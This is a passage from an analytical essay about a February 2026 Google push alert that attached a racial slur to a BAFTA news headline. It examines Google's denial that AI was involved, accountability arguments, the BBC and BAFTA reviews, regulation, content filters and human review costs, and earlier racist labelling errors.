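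The safety filter poses a more serious problem for Google's denial. In the statement The Daily Beast quoted, Google blamed its filters in the sentence right after the denial. Google has not said whether the filter was a blocklist, which is not AI under any of these definitions, or a classifier trained on examples of offensive text, which is AI under all of them. If it was a classifier, the cause Google named was the failure of an AI system, which contradicts its denial.

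### "No generative AI" and "no AI"

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that no generative model wrote the alert's text with the stronger claim that no AI of any kind played a part in the error.

Google's words, taken literally, make the stronger claim. Deadline's clarification reported the weaker one, that the alert "was not AI-generated", then quoted the stronger one two sentences later. Google was responding to reports that AI had generated the alert, so its spokesperson may have meant only to deny that. In early 2026, many people used "AI" to mean chatbots and similar products, and the spokesperson could easily have done the same without intending to mislead anyone.

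The BBC's account, which NDTV relays, supports only the weaker claim. According to that account, the software reused a slur it had found in online reports, which does not require a generative model. Engineers do often use trained models to detect a term in many articles and decide whether it describes them, but NDTV's article doesn't mention AI.

The evidence for the weaker claim is fairly good: Google's explicit denial, the publisher's unaltered headline, the template-like wording and the lack of any sourced report to the contrary. The only evidence for the stronger claim is Google's word, and the company has not explained what it meant by "AI". The stronger claim could still be true, since a lookup followed by a failed blocklist would fit everything Google said.

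The records of how the slur got into the label would settle the matter if Google also said whether a language model wrote or selected any of the text and whether the filter that failed was a trained model. If both answers were no and the records showed no trained model behind the link, the denial would hold in its stronger sense. If either the link or the filter used a trained model, only the weaker claim would hold.

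Outsiders could also look for clues without Google's help by collecting screenshots of other alerts that used the phrase "see more on". If the labels after that phrase were tidy, singular names such as "Tourette syndrome", they probably came from a database of concepts. Lower-case plurals and misspellings would suggest that they came from search queries. Labels that read like newly written phrases, and differed between alerts about the same story, would be the best reason yet to suspect that generative AI was involved.

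## The case that people are responsible, whatever the technology

Some of Google's critics would be no happier if it released those records and they confirmed its whole account of a plain lookup, a failed blocklist and no AI of any kind. They argue that because people built the software, people should answer for what it sent, and that the dispute over the word "AI" is mostly a distraction.

Courquet-Lesaulnier's *If It Wasn't AI, Who Put the N-Word in Google's Push Alert?* gives the fullest version of this view. The essay, which appeared in Northend Agents, was originally an editorial in Word In Black, a site that several Black-owned American newspapers run together.

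### The argument step by step

Courquet-Lesaulnier doesn't number the steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People at Google designed, reviewed and launched the software that sent the alert.
2. Automation reflects those people's choices, and the phrase "accidentally applied" hides them.
3. A "very small subset" of Google's users may still be a great many people.
4. Therefore someone at Google should answer for the alert.

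The editorial's claim that people built the software is hard to dispute, but its reasoning is odd. It argues that if the alert was not the work of AI, it must have come from "human-engineered automation". But people engineer AI too, by choosing the training data, testing the model and deciding where to use it. The question of who at Google was accountable would have been the same if a language model had written the line, so the argument doesn't depend on Google's denial being true.

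The editorial also asks who "exactly wrote" the slur, which may have no good answer. If the label came from search queries, the people who typed it were strangers to Google and to each other. According to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke's *Clarke, Schakowsky and Colleagues Pen a Letter to Google*, ten US representatives had earlier asked Google's parent company to audit its platforms for racial equity. They complained that the output of such technology often reflects the biases of either its programmers or its data. In the BAFTA case the data looks like the likelier source, but Google still decided to show labels from that data on people's phones.

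Courquet-Lesaulnier objects that "accidentally applied" makes the slur sound like "corrupted data", and the complaint is partly right. Google's sentence attributes everything to its systems and mentions no people. But people must have decided to add a topic label beneath another company's headline, to take the label from a source that could contain a slur, and to rely on a filter to catch it. They also decided which stories the software could handle, and evidently didn't exclude stories about racist abuse. Some of these decisions may have been defaults that nobody remembers choosing.

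"Accidentally" is probably a fair description of how the slur got into the alert, since nothing suggests that anyone at Google wanted it there. But the word leaves out how the system was designed.

Courquet-Lesaulnier goes further and says that dismissing racism as a system error shows whom the system "was built to protect, and who it wasn’t". The editorial doesn't have enough evidence for this claim. It cites earlier Google errors, the company's retreat from its diversity programmes, and a 2024 study in *Nature*, which found that AI models made covertly racist decisions about people based on speech patterns associated with Black people. The study concerns a different fault in a different kind of software, and nobody has connected the diversity cuts to the notification team. Google had a filter, so somebody had thought about offensive text. But the filter missed one of the most notorious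 slurs in English, which suggests that nobody had tested it well on this kind of story. That points to carelessness, which is still a serious charge when the risk falls mainly on Black users.

The number of recipients affects how much harm the alert did, but not whether people are responsible for it. If Google's software had sent the slur to 5,000 people, those people would have deserved an explanation as much as 5 million would.

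For a company, "answer for it" can mean explaining what happened, repairing the damage, or disciplining whoever was at fault. The editorial's premises support the first two, but not its suggestion that someone should lose their job, which depends on facts outsiders don't have. For example, if an engineer had warned about the label and a manager had ignored the warning, the engineer would deserve no blame and the manager might deserve a lot.

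### Whether the cause changes the harm

Green argues in *The Guardrail Crisis* that a person who finds the slur on a lock screen suffers the same harm whether a language model or a keyword matcher put it there. The essay is unreliable on facts. It dates the ceremony to 16 February, six days early, and says that the OECD monitor's analysts found signs of "AI-like content processing", a phrase that does not appear in the monitor's current entry. It also credits the remark that "automation reflects choices" to commentary on the OECD's classification, although the same words appear in Courquet-Lesaulnier's editorial. The essay therefore adds little as a second source, though its argument about harm mostly holds up on its own merits.

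Courquet-Lesaulnier supports a similar point with an example from the activist Brittany Packnett. A classmate had repeatedly threatened Packnett, who learned later that he had a traumatic brain injury. The injury explained his behaviour but had not made her any safer. Similarly, recipients had already read the slur in the alert by the time Google explained where it came from. The editorial adds that the alert used the "hard er" spelling, so no recipient could have taken it for the friendlier form ending in "a" that some Black speakers use among themselves.

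But people do care about intent. *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026), from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports new research on television, radio and on-demand programmes. Viewers and listeners found discriminatory language more problematic than swearing, and, as the title indicates, context and intent influenced their judgements. The research did not cover phone alerts, but people who read them probably feel much the same. Someone who learned that a Google employee had typed the slur as a joke would presumably be angrier than someone who learned that software had fetched it.

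This doesn't weaken Green's argument much, because neither a language model nor a lookup table bears anyone malice. Learning which one produced the slur gives a recipient little reason to feel better or worse about reading it.

The technology does affect what recipients can expect in future. Google could repair a lookup table by deleting one entry, and check the rest for other slurs. A model that matches expressions by meaning could make the same mistake with a word nobody thought to check. Green's description of the technology as "entirely irrelevant" from the recipient's perspective is too strong, because it matters to anyone wondering whether it is safe to leave notifications on.

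Causing harm isn't enough to make someone responsible. Davidson's shout hurt people, but it was an involuntary tic that he could not have stopped. Google's position is weakest on this point because, although its alert was also unintended, it can test its notification software, change it or turn it off.

### An error that nobody decided to make

Defenders of Google could reply that an unintended error is different from a decision like the one the BBC made in 2020. On 28 July that year, its regional news programme *Points West* said the N-word in full while reporting an attack on a health worker in Bristol. According to Ofcom's *Points West, BBC 1, 28 July 2020*, the BBC explained that a team including senior editorial figures had considered the context and decided to use the word. The director-general apologised after a backlash. Press Gazette reports that the BBC then required staff to refer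 every decision about racist language to the head of their division.

In the *Points West* case, the BBC could identify who had made the decision and change who was allowed to make such decisions. In February 2026 nobody at the BBC chose to broadcast the slur, and apparently nobody at Google chose to include it in the notification, so a rule about referring such decisions upwards would not have helped.

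Google didn't choose the word, but it may still have been careless. People are normally responsible for unintended harm if they could have foreseen it and prevented it with reasonable effort, as when a driver changes lanes without looking. Google had foreseen offensive text in general, since it had filters for it. Whether it should have foreseen that the slur could appear in this way depends on how the software produced it and on what Google's tests had shown. If the same software had proposed the same label for earlier stories and a filter had removed it each time, Google would have had plenty of warning in its logs.

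Fault may also be spread over many teams. One might maintain the database, another the "see more on" template and a third the filter. The database team may never have meant its names for display, the template team may have assumed the names were clean, and the filter team may have assumed that risky stories would never reach it. Each assumption could be reasonable by itself. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group does harm but no single member did enough to deserve the blame.

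This is a good argument against sacking one engineer to satisfy the public, but a poor reason for the company to say little. Google assigned the work to the teams and is the only party that can see how their work fits together. Its engineers have a method for such cases, the "blameless postmortem", which they have recommended to the rest of the industry for years. Staff write down what happened, what caused it and what they will change, without accusing individuals. Google may well have written one about the BAFTA alert. If so, a public version would answer most of Courquet-Lesaulnier's questions without naming anyone.

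The last reply is that Google apologised within about a day and removed the alert quickly, which counts in its favour. But an apology doesn't explain the cause, and the BBC and BAFTA, which had also apologised by then, didn't treat their apologies as the end of the matter. Google removed the alert from people's devices, so it could presumably have sent an apology to those same devices, which a broadcaster couldn't have done. None of the coverage mentions such an apology.

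### What the BBC disclosed

The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, the final stage of the corporation's internal complaints process, published its finding on 8 April 2026. STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026) lists three breaches: broadcasting the slur, failing to edit it out of a delayed programme, and leaving it on iPlayer until the next morning. The unit said the broadcast was "highly offensive" and had no editorial justification, but accepted that it was unintentional.

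Most of the detail about how it happened had come out a month earlier, in a letter from the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, to a committee of MPs. RTÉ's *BBC 'profoundly regrets' racial slur controversy at BAFTAs, says Director-General Tim Davie* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Davidson had shouted the slur twice within 10 minutes. The first shout came while Jordan and Lindo were on stage, and nobody in the broadcast truck heard it. The editors heard the second, during the acceptance speech of Wunmi Mosaku, another *Sinners* actor, and cut it immediately.

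Soon afterwards, BAFTA and others told the editors in the truck that someone had shouted a slur. The editors thought this was the one they had just removed. Courquet-Lesaulnier writes that Warner Bros., the studio behind *Sinners*, formally asked for the slur to be cut, and many people were angry that it wasn't. The editors may not have looked again because they believed it was already gone.

The complaints unit believed the production team for two reasons. The first shout was "extremely indistinct", and the team had followed the rules on offensive language when it recognised the word ten minutes later. The unit saw no reason to think staff would apply the rules once and deliberately ignore them the other time. This is fairly convincing evidence that the team did not break the rules on purpose, but less convincing evidence that it took enough care, since the editors could have asked which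 award the callers were talking about.

The unit was harsher about iPlayer. After the broadcast, viewers told the BBC about the first shout, but the team on site believed it wasn't audible. The unit called the delay over the iPlayer recording "a serious mistake", partly because people who played it already knowing about the slur were more likely to make the word out.

The decision to take the programme down came at about 9.30 on Monday morning, according to the finding. Davie wrote in his letter that it came down at 11.47, more than two hours later and nearly 15 hours after the broadcast had ended.

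The BBC named the people speaking for it and made some specific promises. Screen Daily (2026) reports that Kate Phillips, the chief content officer, promised to assess on-air risks before major live events, review how staff monitor what goes to air, and remind teams how to remove programmes from iPlayer. Cooper-Fiske (2026), in *BBC found to have breached editorial standards over Bafta racial slur*, adds that Phillips sent apology letters to Jordan, Lindo and Davidson. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026) quotes Phillips saying that the BBC "must learn from our mistakes".

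### What BAFTA and Google disclosed

BAFTA commissioned an outside review from RISE Associates. On 10 April, BAFTA (2026) accepted the findings in full and published the review's conclusion, but not the whole report. RISE found that BAFTA had not fully appreciated the risk of a live broadcast appearance, that staff had not passed early warning signs to their superiors, and that nobody had clear operational command once things went wrong. It found no malicious intent. BAFTA apologised to the Black community, to disabled people, including people with Tourette syndrome, and to its members, guests and viewers.

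The conclusion names no individual and gives no times, so readers can't tell what the warning signs were or who failed to pass them on. RISE says the evidence doesn't support calling BAFTA institutionally racist, which it defines as having racial bias built into an organisation's systems, policies and culture that produces discriminatory outcomes whatever individuals intend. Courquet-Lesaulnier accuses Google of something close to this. One faulty alert could not prove such a charge, which seems to be why the editorial calls Google "a repeat offender" and cites older cases.

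Google does not appear to have published anything about the alert beyond what a spokesperson told reporters. The Free Press Journal and other outlets could do little more than compile those quotations. There seems to be no blog post, incident report or later account of what the "improved guardrails" were.

| | BBC | BAFTA | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who investigated | Its own complaints unit | RISE Associates, which BAFTA commissioned | Not disclosed |
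| What it published | A finding with reasons, after a letter to MPs | The review's conclusion | Nothing beyond statements to reporters |
| Cause given | Editors missed one slur, cut another and confused the two | Poor planning, warnings not passed on, no clear command | Software replaced a euphemism and filters failed |
| Timing | Decision at about 9.30, removal at 11.47 | None in the conclusion | "Quickly" and "immediately" |
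| Changes promised | Risk planning, live monitoring, iPlayer removals | Escalation, inclusion planning, gaps in staff knowledge | "Improved guardrails" |

The comparison is a little unfair to Google. The BBC broadcast the slur to a national audience on a programme with a two-hour delay, and BAFTA ran the event, so both had more to explain. Neither of their accounts was fully independent, since one came from inside the BBC and BAFTA commissioned the other. Google can fairly keep its blocklist private, because too much detail about its filters would help people get around them, but it could still say when it sent the alert and how many people received it.

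The comparison also shows that vagueness can help a reputation. The BBC looks slower than Google because it gave the times, whereas Google only used the word "quickly". Google may have been fast, perhaps much faster than the BBC, but nobody outside the company can check.

### Who had a duty to explain

The BBC explained itself partly because it had to. Ofcom's *New procedures for handling content standards complaints, investigations and sanctions* (2017) states that the BBC's broadcasting and on-demand services must comply with the Broadcasting Code, which Ofcom enforces. Viewers must complain to the BBC first. The complaint can go through two rounds with the BBC before it reaches the Executive Complaints Unit, and Ofcom will consider it only after that, except in unusual circumstances (Ofcom, 2017).

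Under that rule, complainants had to finish the BBC's process first, so Ofcom logged the complaints it received in the first week under race discrimination and closed them. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) puts the total at 129 by 2 March, including 2 on the Sunday night of the broadcast, 80 on Monday and 34 on Tuesday. The low figure for Sunday fits the BBC's claim that the word was hard to hear, but people often complain the next morning, after reading the news. The BBC said it had also received a large number of complaints.

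Ofcom released its figures because someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to public bodies. Google and BAFTA, a charity, have no such obligation. The Charity Commission, as BAFTA's regulator, expects trustees to report serious incidents to it, but this does not require them to tell the public. BAFTA chose to publish its review's conclusion under pressure from members and guests who were angry with it.

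Broadcasting law almost certainly doesn't cover the Google alert, because a line of text on a phone is not a television or radio programme. If the BBC's own news app had sent the same words, people could at least have complained to Ofcom, which publishes a separate bulletin on complaints about BBC Online every two months.

The Online Safety Act 2023 probably doesn't cover the BAFTA alert, although it does apply to Google's search engine. The Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers search results, defined as what a search engine presents in response to a user's request, and content that users share with one another. Nobody requested the alert, and Google's software supplied the offending line. Even for the content it does cover, the Act mainly requires companies to assess risks and to protect users from illegal material and children from harmful material, which includes racial abuse. It doesn't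 require a public explanation each time something goes wrong.

European law has similar gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to assess the broad risks of its search engine every year and submit to outside audits, but neither the assessments nor the audits have to mention a single bad notification. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Its list of high-risk uses does not include news alerts. The Act also requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but that rule did not yet apply in February 2026, and an "AI-generated" label would not have explained the slur.

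Green worries that companies could escape the AI Act by denying that their software is AI. This is a reasonable concern in general, although regulators and courts, not companies, decide what meets the legal definition. Here the denial gained Google little legally, because it would have had no duty under the Act to explain the error even if it had said that AI wrote the alert.

Some recipients were probably in the United States, judging by Price's remark about Black History Month. American rules on indecent broadcasts cover radio and television stations, not phone apps, and the country had no general federal AI law in February 2026.

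A lawsuit might force Google to disclose more than any of these rules would. Britain's Equality Act 2010 can treat unwanted conduct related to race as harassment because of its effect on a person's dignity, even if nobody intended that effect, and the Act covers free services. A recipient in Britain could try to bring a claim, and a court could order Google to hand over documents. The claim would be difficult to win, because a judge would have to consider whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, and one automated alert, quickly withdrawn, is very different from an ordinary harassment case.

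Politicians can also ask an organisation to explain its failures. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Tim Davie CBE, Director General, BBC* (2026) is dated 25 February, the day after Google's apology. Radio Royal's *BBC investigating serious mistake after racial slur shouted during BAFTAs broadcast* reports that the chair, Caroline Dinenage, asked what "specific systems" the BBC had for keeping offensive language off the air and why they had failed. The committee published Davie's reply, *Letter from Tim Davie CBE, Director General, BBC* (2026), nine days later. Dinenage's questions would apply equally to Google's notification filters, but the letter was about the BBC's coverage, and there is no sign that any legislator sent Google a similar one.

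## Could a filter or an editor have stopped it?

Google, the people who suspected AI and the critics who blamed Google's staff all think something should have caught the slur before the alert went out, but they disagree about how easy that would have been. Checking the finished label against a short list of banned words would almost certainly have stopped the alert, with very little effort. Research up to late 2026 shows that software still can't reliably tell a racist text from a text about racism, but this case hardly required that skill.

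### What a blocklist catches

A blocklist is a fixed list of words that a program compares with each text. If a word matches, the program blocks the text, regardless of who wrote it or why. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match.

In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from registering accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Filtering the N-word has the same problem, because a common British word for a stifled laugh contains it. Matching only whole words solves this, but a list with only the singular then misses the plural. People also evade filters by swapping letters for digits, and a filter loose enough to ignore a missing letter would block news about Niger.

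| Matching rule | Slur, singular | Slur, plural | Slur with a digit for a letter | Word for a stifled laugh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole words, singular only on the list | Blocks | Misses | Misses | Passes |
| The same letters anywhere in the text | Blocks | Blocks | Misses | Wrongly blocks |
| Whole words, every form on the list, after turning digits back into letters | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |

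The third rule takes a little more work to set up, but it isn't advanced. A topic label doesn't need all of it, because nobody was trying to sneak a disguised slur past Google. Checking for the ordinary singular and plural forms of a slur would cover most of the risk.

Google's filter "did not properly trigger", perhaps because it never checked the label in the BAFTA alert. A list with only the singular form of the slur could also explain the failure, since the label was probably plural, but this seems less likely because it would be an elementary mistake for a company that has filtered search results for decades.

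Blocklists have a bad reputation because they ignore context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined two word lists and two classifiers that AI developers use to remove unwanted text from training data. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to web text in general. Still, a filter applied to other people's work can remove a lot of harmless writing.

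### How a classifier decides

A classifier usually learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled offensive or inoffensive. It picks up which words and combinations go with each label, then gives a new text a score, say from 0 to 1. The developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the text. The system would block a text that scores 0.62 if the threshold were 0.5, but send it if the threshold were 0.7.

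Lowering a filter's threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including one from Google and one from its sister company Jigsaw. On a set of reader comments, half of them toxic, Google's service missed 1.8% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Jigsaw's Perspective API missed 20.9% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Thresholds explain only part of this difference, because Perspective was also much better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones.

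Some newer classifiers are language models that take a written policy and a piece of text and judge whether the text breaks the policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a policy that mentions racial slurs and returns the probability of a violation. The policy is easy to edit, but the model still has to interpret it. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are turning to these models as Jigsaw retires Perspective.

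If Google's notification filter resembled the commercial service that Hartmann and colleagues tested, it would have been more likely to block too much than to miss one of the best-known slurs in English. This is another reason to suspect that the filter never received the label.

### Telling a quotation from an insult

Classifiers often confuse mentioning a slur with using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing each hateful statement with an expert's reply that repeated some of its wording in order to reject it. When asked whether the writer was using the hateful language or mentioning it, GPT-4, then one of the best models, mistook 20% of the replies for genuine hate, but only 4% of the hateful statements for mentions.

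The researchers then asked directly whether each text was hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. Quotation marks seemed to increase GPT-4's errors, though they ought to help. It wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained them and 7.2% of the others. But those percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 got two of them wrong. A larger set of replies to misinformation showed the same pattern.

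When the prompt explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its false alarm rate on the replies fell from 8.9% to about 1.6%. The share of real hate speech it caught also fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%.

A later paper, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025), tested three fairly small language models with different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. It used three collections of text, including HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, some of which quote hate speech to denounce it. More detailed definitions reduced missed cases in some tests and mainly reduced false alarms in others, and the effect varied by model. A more detailed policy therefore does not reliably reduce any one kind of error.

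*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) tested four current models from Chinese companies on HateCheck. All four scored above 0.95 on a measure that averages accuracy on hateful and harmless texts, but one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations, or about 16%. Its explanations show that it had recognised them as quotations. One explanation was that the text "repeats a derogatory phrase" even though it was "presented as a quotation". The errors are therefore partly a disagreement about policy, over whether quoting hate speech is itself an offence.

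The N-word is especially hard for these systems. Chance and Chang tested nine of them on 300 social media posts, 100 of which contained the N-word. Members of the groups that the slurs target had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as to express friendship or pride. On the N-word posts, nearly every system agreed with the majority of these judges less often than expected by chance, and the best, Llama 3, was barely above chance. Most of the models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, still lists distinguishing mentions from uses among the questions for researchers to study.

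Most of this research is about false alarms, but Google's filter let a slur through, so the difficulty of recognising quotations is a weak excuse. That difficulty could still have contributed indirectly, because a company whose filter keeps blocking legitimate news about racism may make the filter more lenient and then miss more real slurs. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for insulting ones.

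A classifier trained to be lenient with news coverage might let the slur through if it read the whole BAFTA notification, because the headline makes the text look like news. If it checked the label beneath the headline separately, it would find only the slur, with nothing to suggest a quotation.

### Where the check has to go

Google has not said where in the process its filter failed, so what follows is analysis based on its statement that the software replaced a euphemism with the slur. A filter could have examined the text at several points:

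- **The source pages.** If these contained only "N-word", a filter would have passed them, and rightly, since they were ordinary news reports.
- **The stored name.** Engineers often check text from outside more carefully than text from their own database. If the filter skipped stored names because someone assumed they were clean, it never examined the slur.
- **The template.** "See more on" is harmless, and someone could have approved it once, long before the ceremony.
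- **The finished text.** This is the first point at which the slur appears in the words that users will read, so even a crude blocklist would find it here.

The check has to come after the last step that can change the words.

If the software instead found the slur on web pages, as BBC's *Google apologises for Baftas alert to 'see more' on racial slur* says, a filter on those pages could have found the word. But a page can print a slur for good reasons, as in a court report, or contain one only in a reader's comment. Excluding every such page would remove a lot of legitimate journalism. A check on the finished text would work under either account without excluding any pages.

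Google already does something similar for autocomplete, the feature that suggests searches as people type. Google says in a blog post that its systems recognise hateful phrases in potential suggestions and block those suggestions from appearing. Its help page adds that staff remove bad suggestions that the software misses. Removal by staff works better for autocomplete than for notifications, because most people haven't typed the search yet when a bad suggestion is removed, so they are spared from seeing it. A notification goes to all its recipients at once, so removing it later doesn't help anyone who has already looked at their phone.

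### What a strict blocklist would cost

The usual objection to blocklists, that they silence people, matters much less for a label that Google's own software produces than for a social network post, which may be someone's account of being abused. If a blocklist had rejected the label, Google could have used the next one, such as "Tourette syndrome", or left out the "see more on" line, and The Hollywood Reporter's headline and article would still have reached the same people. The list could also be much stricter than one for users' posts, because hardly anyone would notice a wrongly rejected label.

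Book titles are a harder case for a filter. In 2002 Randall Kennedy, a law professor at Harvard, published a serious history of the N-word. Its title is the slur, followed by the subtitle *The Strange Career of a Troublesome Word*. If a newspaper reviewed a new edition and Google's software picked the book as the topic, a strict blocklist would reject the title even though it is an accurate label.

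That drawback is real but small. The label could be "Randall Kennedy", and anyone who wanted the book could still search for its title. Showing the full title would also be risky, because a lock screen has little room and might cut off the subtitle, leaving only "see more on" and the slur. A program that replaces euphemisms could do even worse with Jabari Asim's 2007 book *The N Word*, by changing the title Asim chose.

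Google has dealt with this problem in autocomplete. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* reports on a 2018 policy under which sensitive book titles and song lyrics could still appear if something made their source clear. Notifications could follow a similar rule, though leaving out the title would be safer because people who receive a notification haven't asked for it, unlike people who have typed half of a book's title into search.

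Publishers' headlines need different treatment. If the newspaper puts the full title of Kennedy's book in its headline, Google shouldn't quietly rewrite it, because readers would attribute the new wording to the newspaper. Blocking the article everywhere would be worse, since it would punish a publisher for reviewing a book about racism. Google could instead hold the notification for a person to check and leave the article available in Search and Discover. A strict rule for labels and a more careful one for headlines would avoid most of the damage that blocklists do elsewhere.

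### What human review would cost

A newsroom would normally have an editor read an alert before sending it. Whether this would be practical for Google depends on how many different texts it sends, since an editor needs to read each text only once, even if it goes to a million people.

Google doesn't publish the figures, so every number in this calculation is invented except two prices further down. Suppose the app sends 200,000 different notifications a day, a reviewer costs $30 an hour including overheads, and most notifications take 30 seconds to check, while those on sensitive stories take a minute.

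daily cost = notifications × (seconds per check ÷ 3,600) × hourly cost

| What people review | Notifications a day | Hours of work a day | Cost a day | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 200,000 | 1,667 | $50,000 | $18.3 million |
| Sensitive stories only | 6,000 | 100 | $3,000 | $1.1 million |
| Audiences above one million only | 1,000 | 8.3 | $250 | $91,000 |

The cost in the last row is too low in practice, because news also breaks at night. Keeping even one reviewer on duty around the clock would cost $720 a day, or about $263,000 a year.

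Google could afford any of these, but reviewing everything would be a poor use of the money. If one label in 10 million contained a slur, the app would produce one every 50 days, and full review would cost $2.5 million for each slur it caught. Reviewing only sensitive stories would cost $150,000 per slur, if all the slurs appeared in those stories. Reviewers would also catch other mistakes, such as misleading headlines, so only part of the cost should be attributed to catching slurs.

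The cost of a full review depends heavily on wages. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsourced moderators, who often suffer serious mental health problems from the work, can earn as little as $1.80 an hour. At that rate, the full review would cost only $3,000 a day, but the low total reflects the low wage more than the merits of the plan. Automatic checks would cost even less. A blocklist would cost almost nothing, and the researchers list Google's moderation service at $0.0005 per 100 characters, so an outside customer would pay about $100 a day to check 200,000 labels of up to 100 characters.

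Choosing which alerts to review by audience size would probably not have worked for the BAFTA alert. Google said that only "a very small subset" of its users received it, so it may have fallen below the threshold for review. Selecting sensitive stories would have worked better, because the euphemism "N-word" is a strong warning sign. If many articles about an event contain it, a person should probably check any label the software attaches to that event.

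People make mistakes too, as the BBC's editors did when they missed the first shout. Someone who has approved 900 harmless weather and football alerts may not read the next one closely. Reviewers also disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the affected groups to judge social media posts containing slurs. Six annotators judged 100 posts containing the N-word, and their agreement across the questions was only 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the writer's identity and intentions were unclear in those posts, unlike in a label from Google, so six reviewers would very likely have agreed about this one.

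### Delay and risk

Review also takes time, and sensitive news tends to come in bursts. If 600 notifications about a riot arrived within an hour, five reviewers spending a minute on each would need two hours to check them all. Delaying a warning about a nearby flood or attack that long could be dangerous. Google should send those warnings without waiting for a reviewer, using wording that people have approved in advance and no automatically chosen topic label.

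Most entertainment news can wait. The Hollywood Reporter's article looked back at the previous evening's ceremony, so readers would have lost nothing by getting it 20 minutes later. Google could have avoided even that delay by sending the headline immediately and leaving the label off, either until someone approved it or permanently. For nearly all labels, leaving them off is better than human review because it causes no delay and is only slightly less convenient.

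Human review makes more sense for the headlines, where Google can't just delete the doubtful words. Hartmann and colleagues describe a common setup where software handles the clear cases and sends borderline ones to a person. For notifications, the software could hold any headline containing a blocklisted word for review. Such headlines should be rare enough for a small team to read properly.

### What "improved guardrails" would have to include

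To prevent a repeat, the "improved guardrails" that Google promised in its statement to Pierre would need at least the following:

- **A blocklist check on the finished label.** It should run after every replacement, cover plurals and examine the label separately from the headline. A classifier could look for offensive phrases that no list contains, but it shouldn't be able to overrule the list.
- **A rule for when the check doesn't run.** Filters crash, time out and get skipped by mistake. Some systems then send the text anyway, which engineers call failing open. Google's should fail closed, so that a label appears only if the filter has actually approved it. If the filter "did not properly trigger" because it never ran, this would be the most important repair.
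- **A ban on replacing a milder expression with an offensive one.** The software can use the slur internally to match articles, as long as it never displays it.
- **A safe default for sensitive stories.** If the articles contain "N-word" or similar euphemisms, the notification should have no automatic label, or only one that a person has approved.
- **Tests on real news.** Google could feed the software old reports of racist abuse, reviews of Kennedy's book and the articles from 23 February, then inspect every label it produces. Running some of these tests with the filter switched off would show whether Google has fixed the faulty replacement as well.

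## Earlier cases and what was done about them

Google could have drawn tests like these from its own history. Since 2015 its software has produced several racist labels and search results, and other companies have made similar mistakes. The BAFTA notification replaced a mild expression with a slur, a much rarer error with only one rough precedent among the cases below. In most cases, companies responded by blocking a word or switching off a feature, often without fixing the cause.

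### Pictures that software misread

Google Photos, released in May 2015, used machine learning to sort people's pictures and name what was in them. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a Black friend "gorillas". The label covered a whole collection of photos, according to Digital Trends. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, promised to take more care over the words applied to photos of people and to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces.

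Years later, two former Google employees told The New York Times that the mistake happened because the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

Google's visible fix was to block certain search terms in Google Photos. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app on 40,000 images. Searches found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, but they failed in a smaller test by The New York Times five years later, so Google seems to have widened the block. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not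 outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had much the same gap.

Google also said it had made its training images more diverse. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, guessed that by 2023 Google and Apple might well be able to tell apes from people but didn't want to risk another scandal. Outsiders couldn't check this while the block was in place. Google has since added a search feature to Photos that uses its Gemini models, but there seems to be no published test of whether it can find gorillas.

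A former employee told The New York Times that, years after the Photos scandal, Google's Nest home-security camera made the same kind of error during internal testing, mistaking some Black people for animals. Google fixed the fault before customers had access to the product.

In April 2020 the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested an image-labelling service that Google sells to other companies. The service labelled a hand-held thermometer "gun" in a picture of a dark-skinned person and "electronic device" in a similar picture of a light-skinned one. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* also describes a better-controlled experiment, in which laying a salmon-coloured patch over the dark-skinned hand in a single picture changed the label from "gun" to "monocular". Both labels were wrong, probably because the service's training images included very few such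 thermometers.

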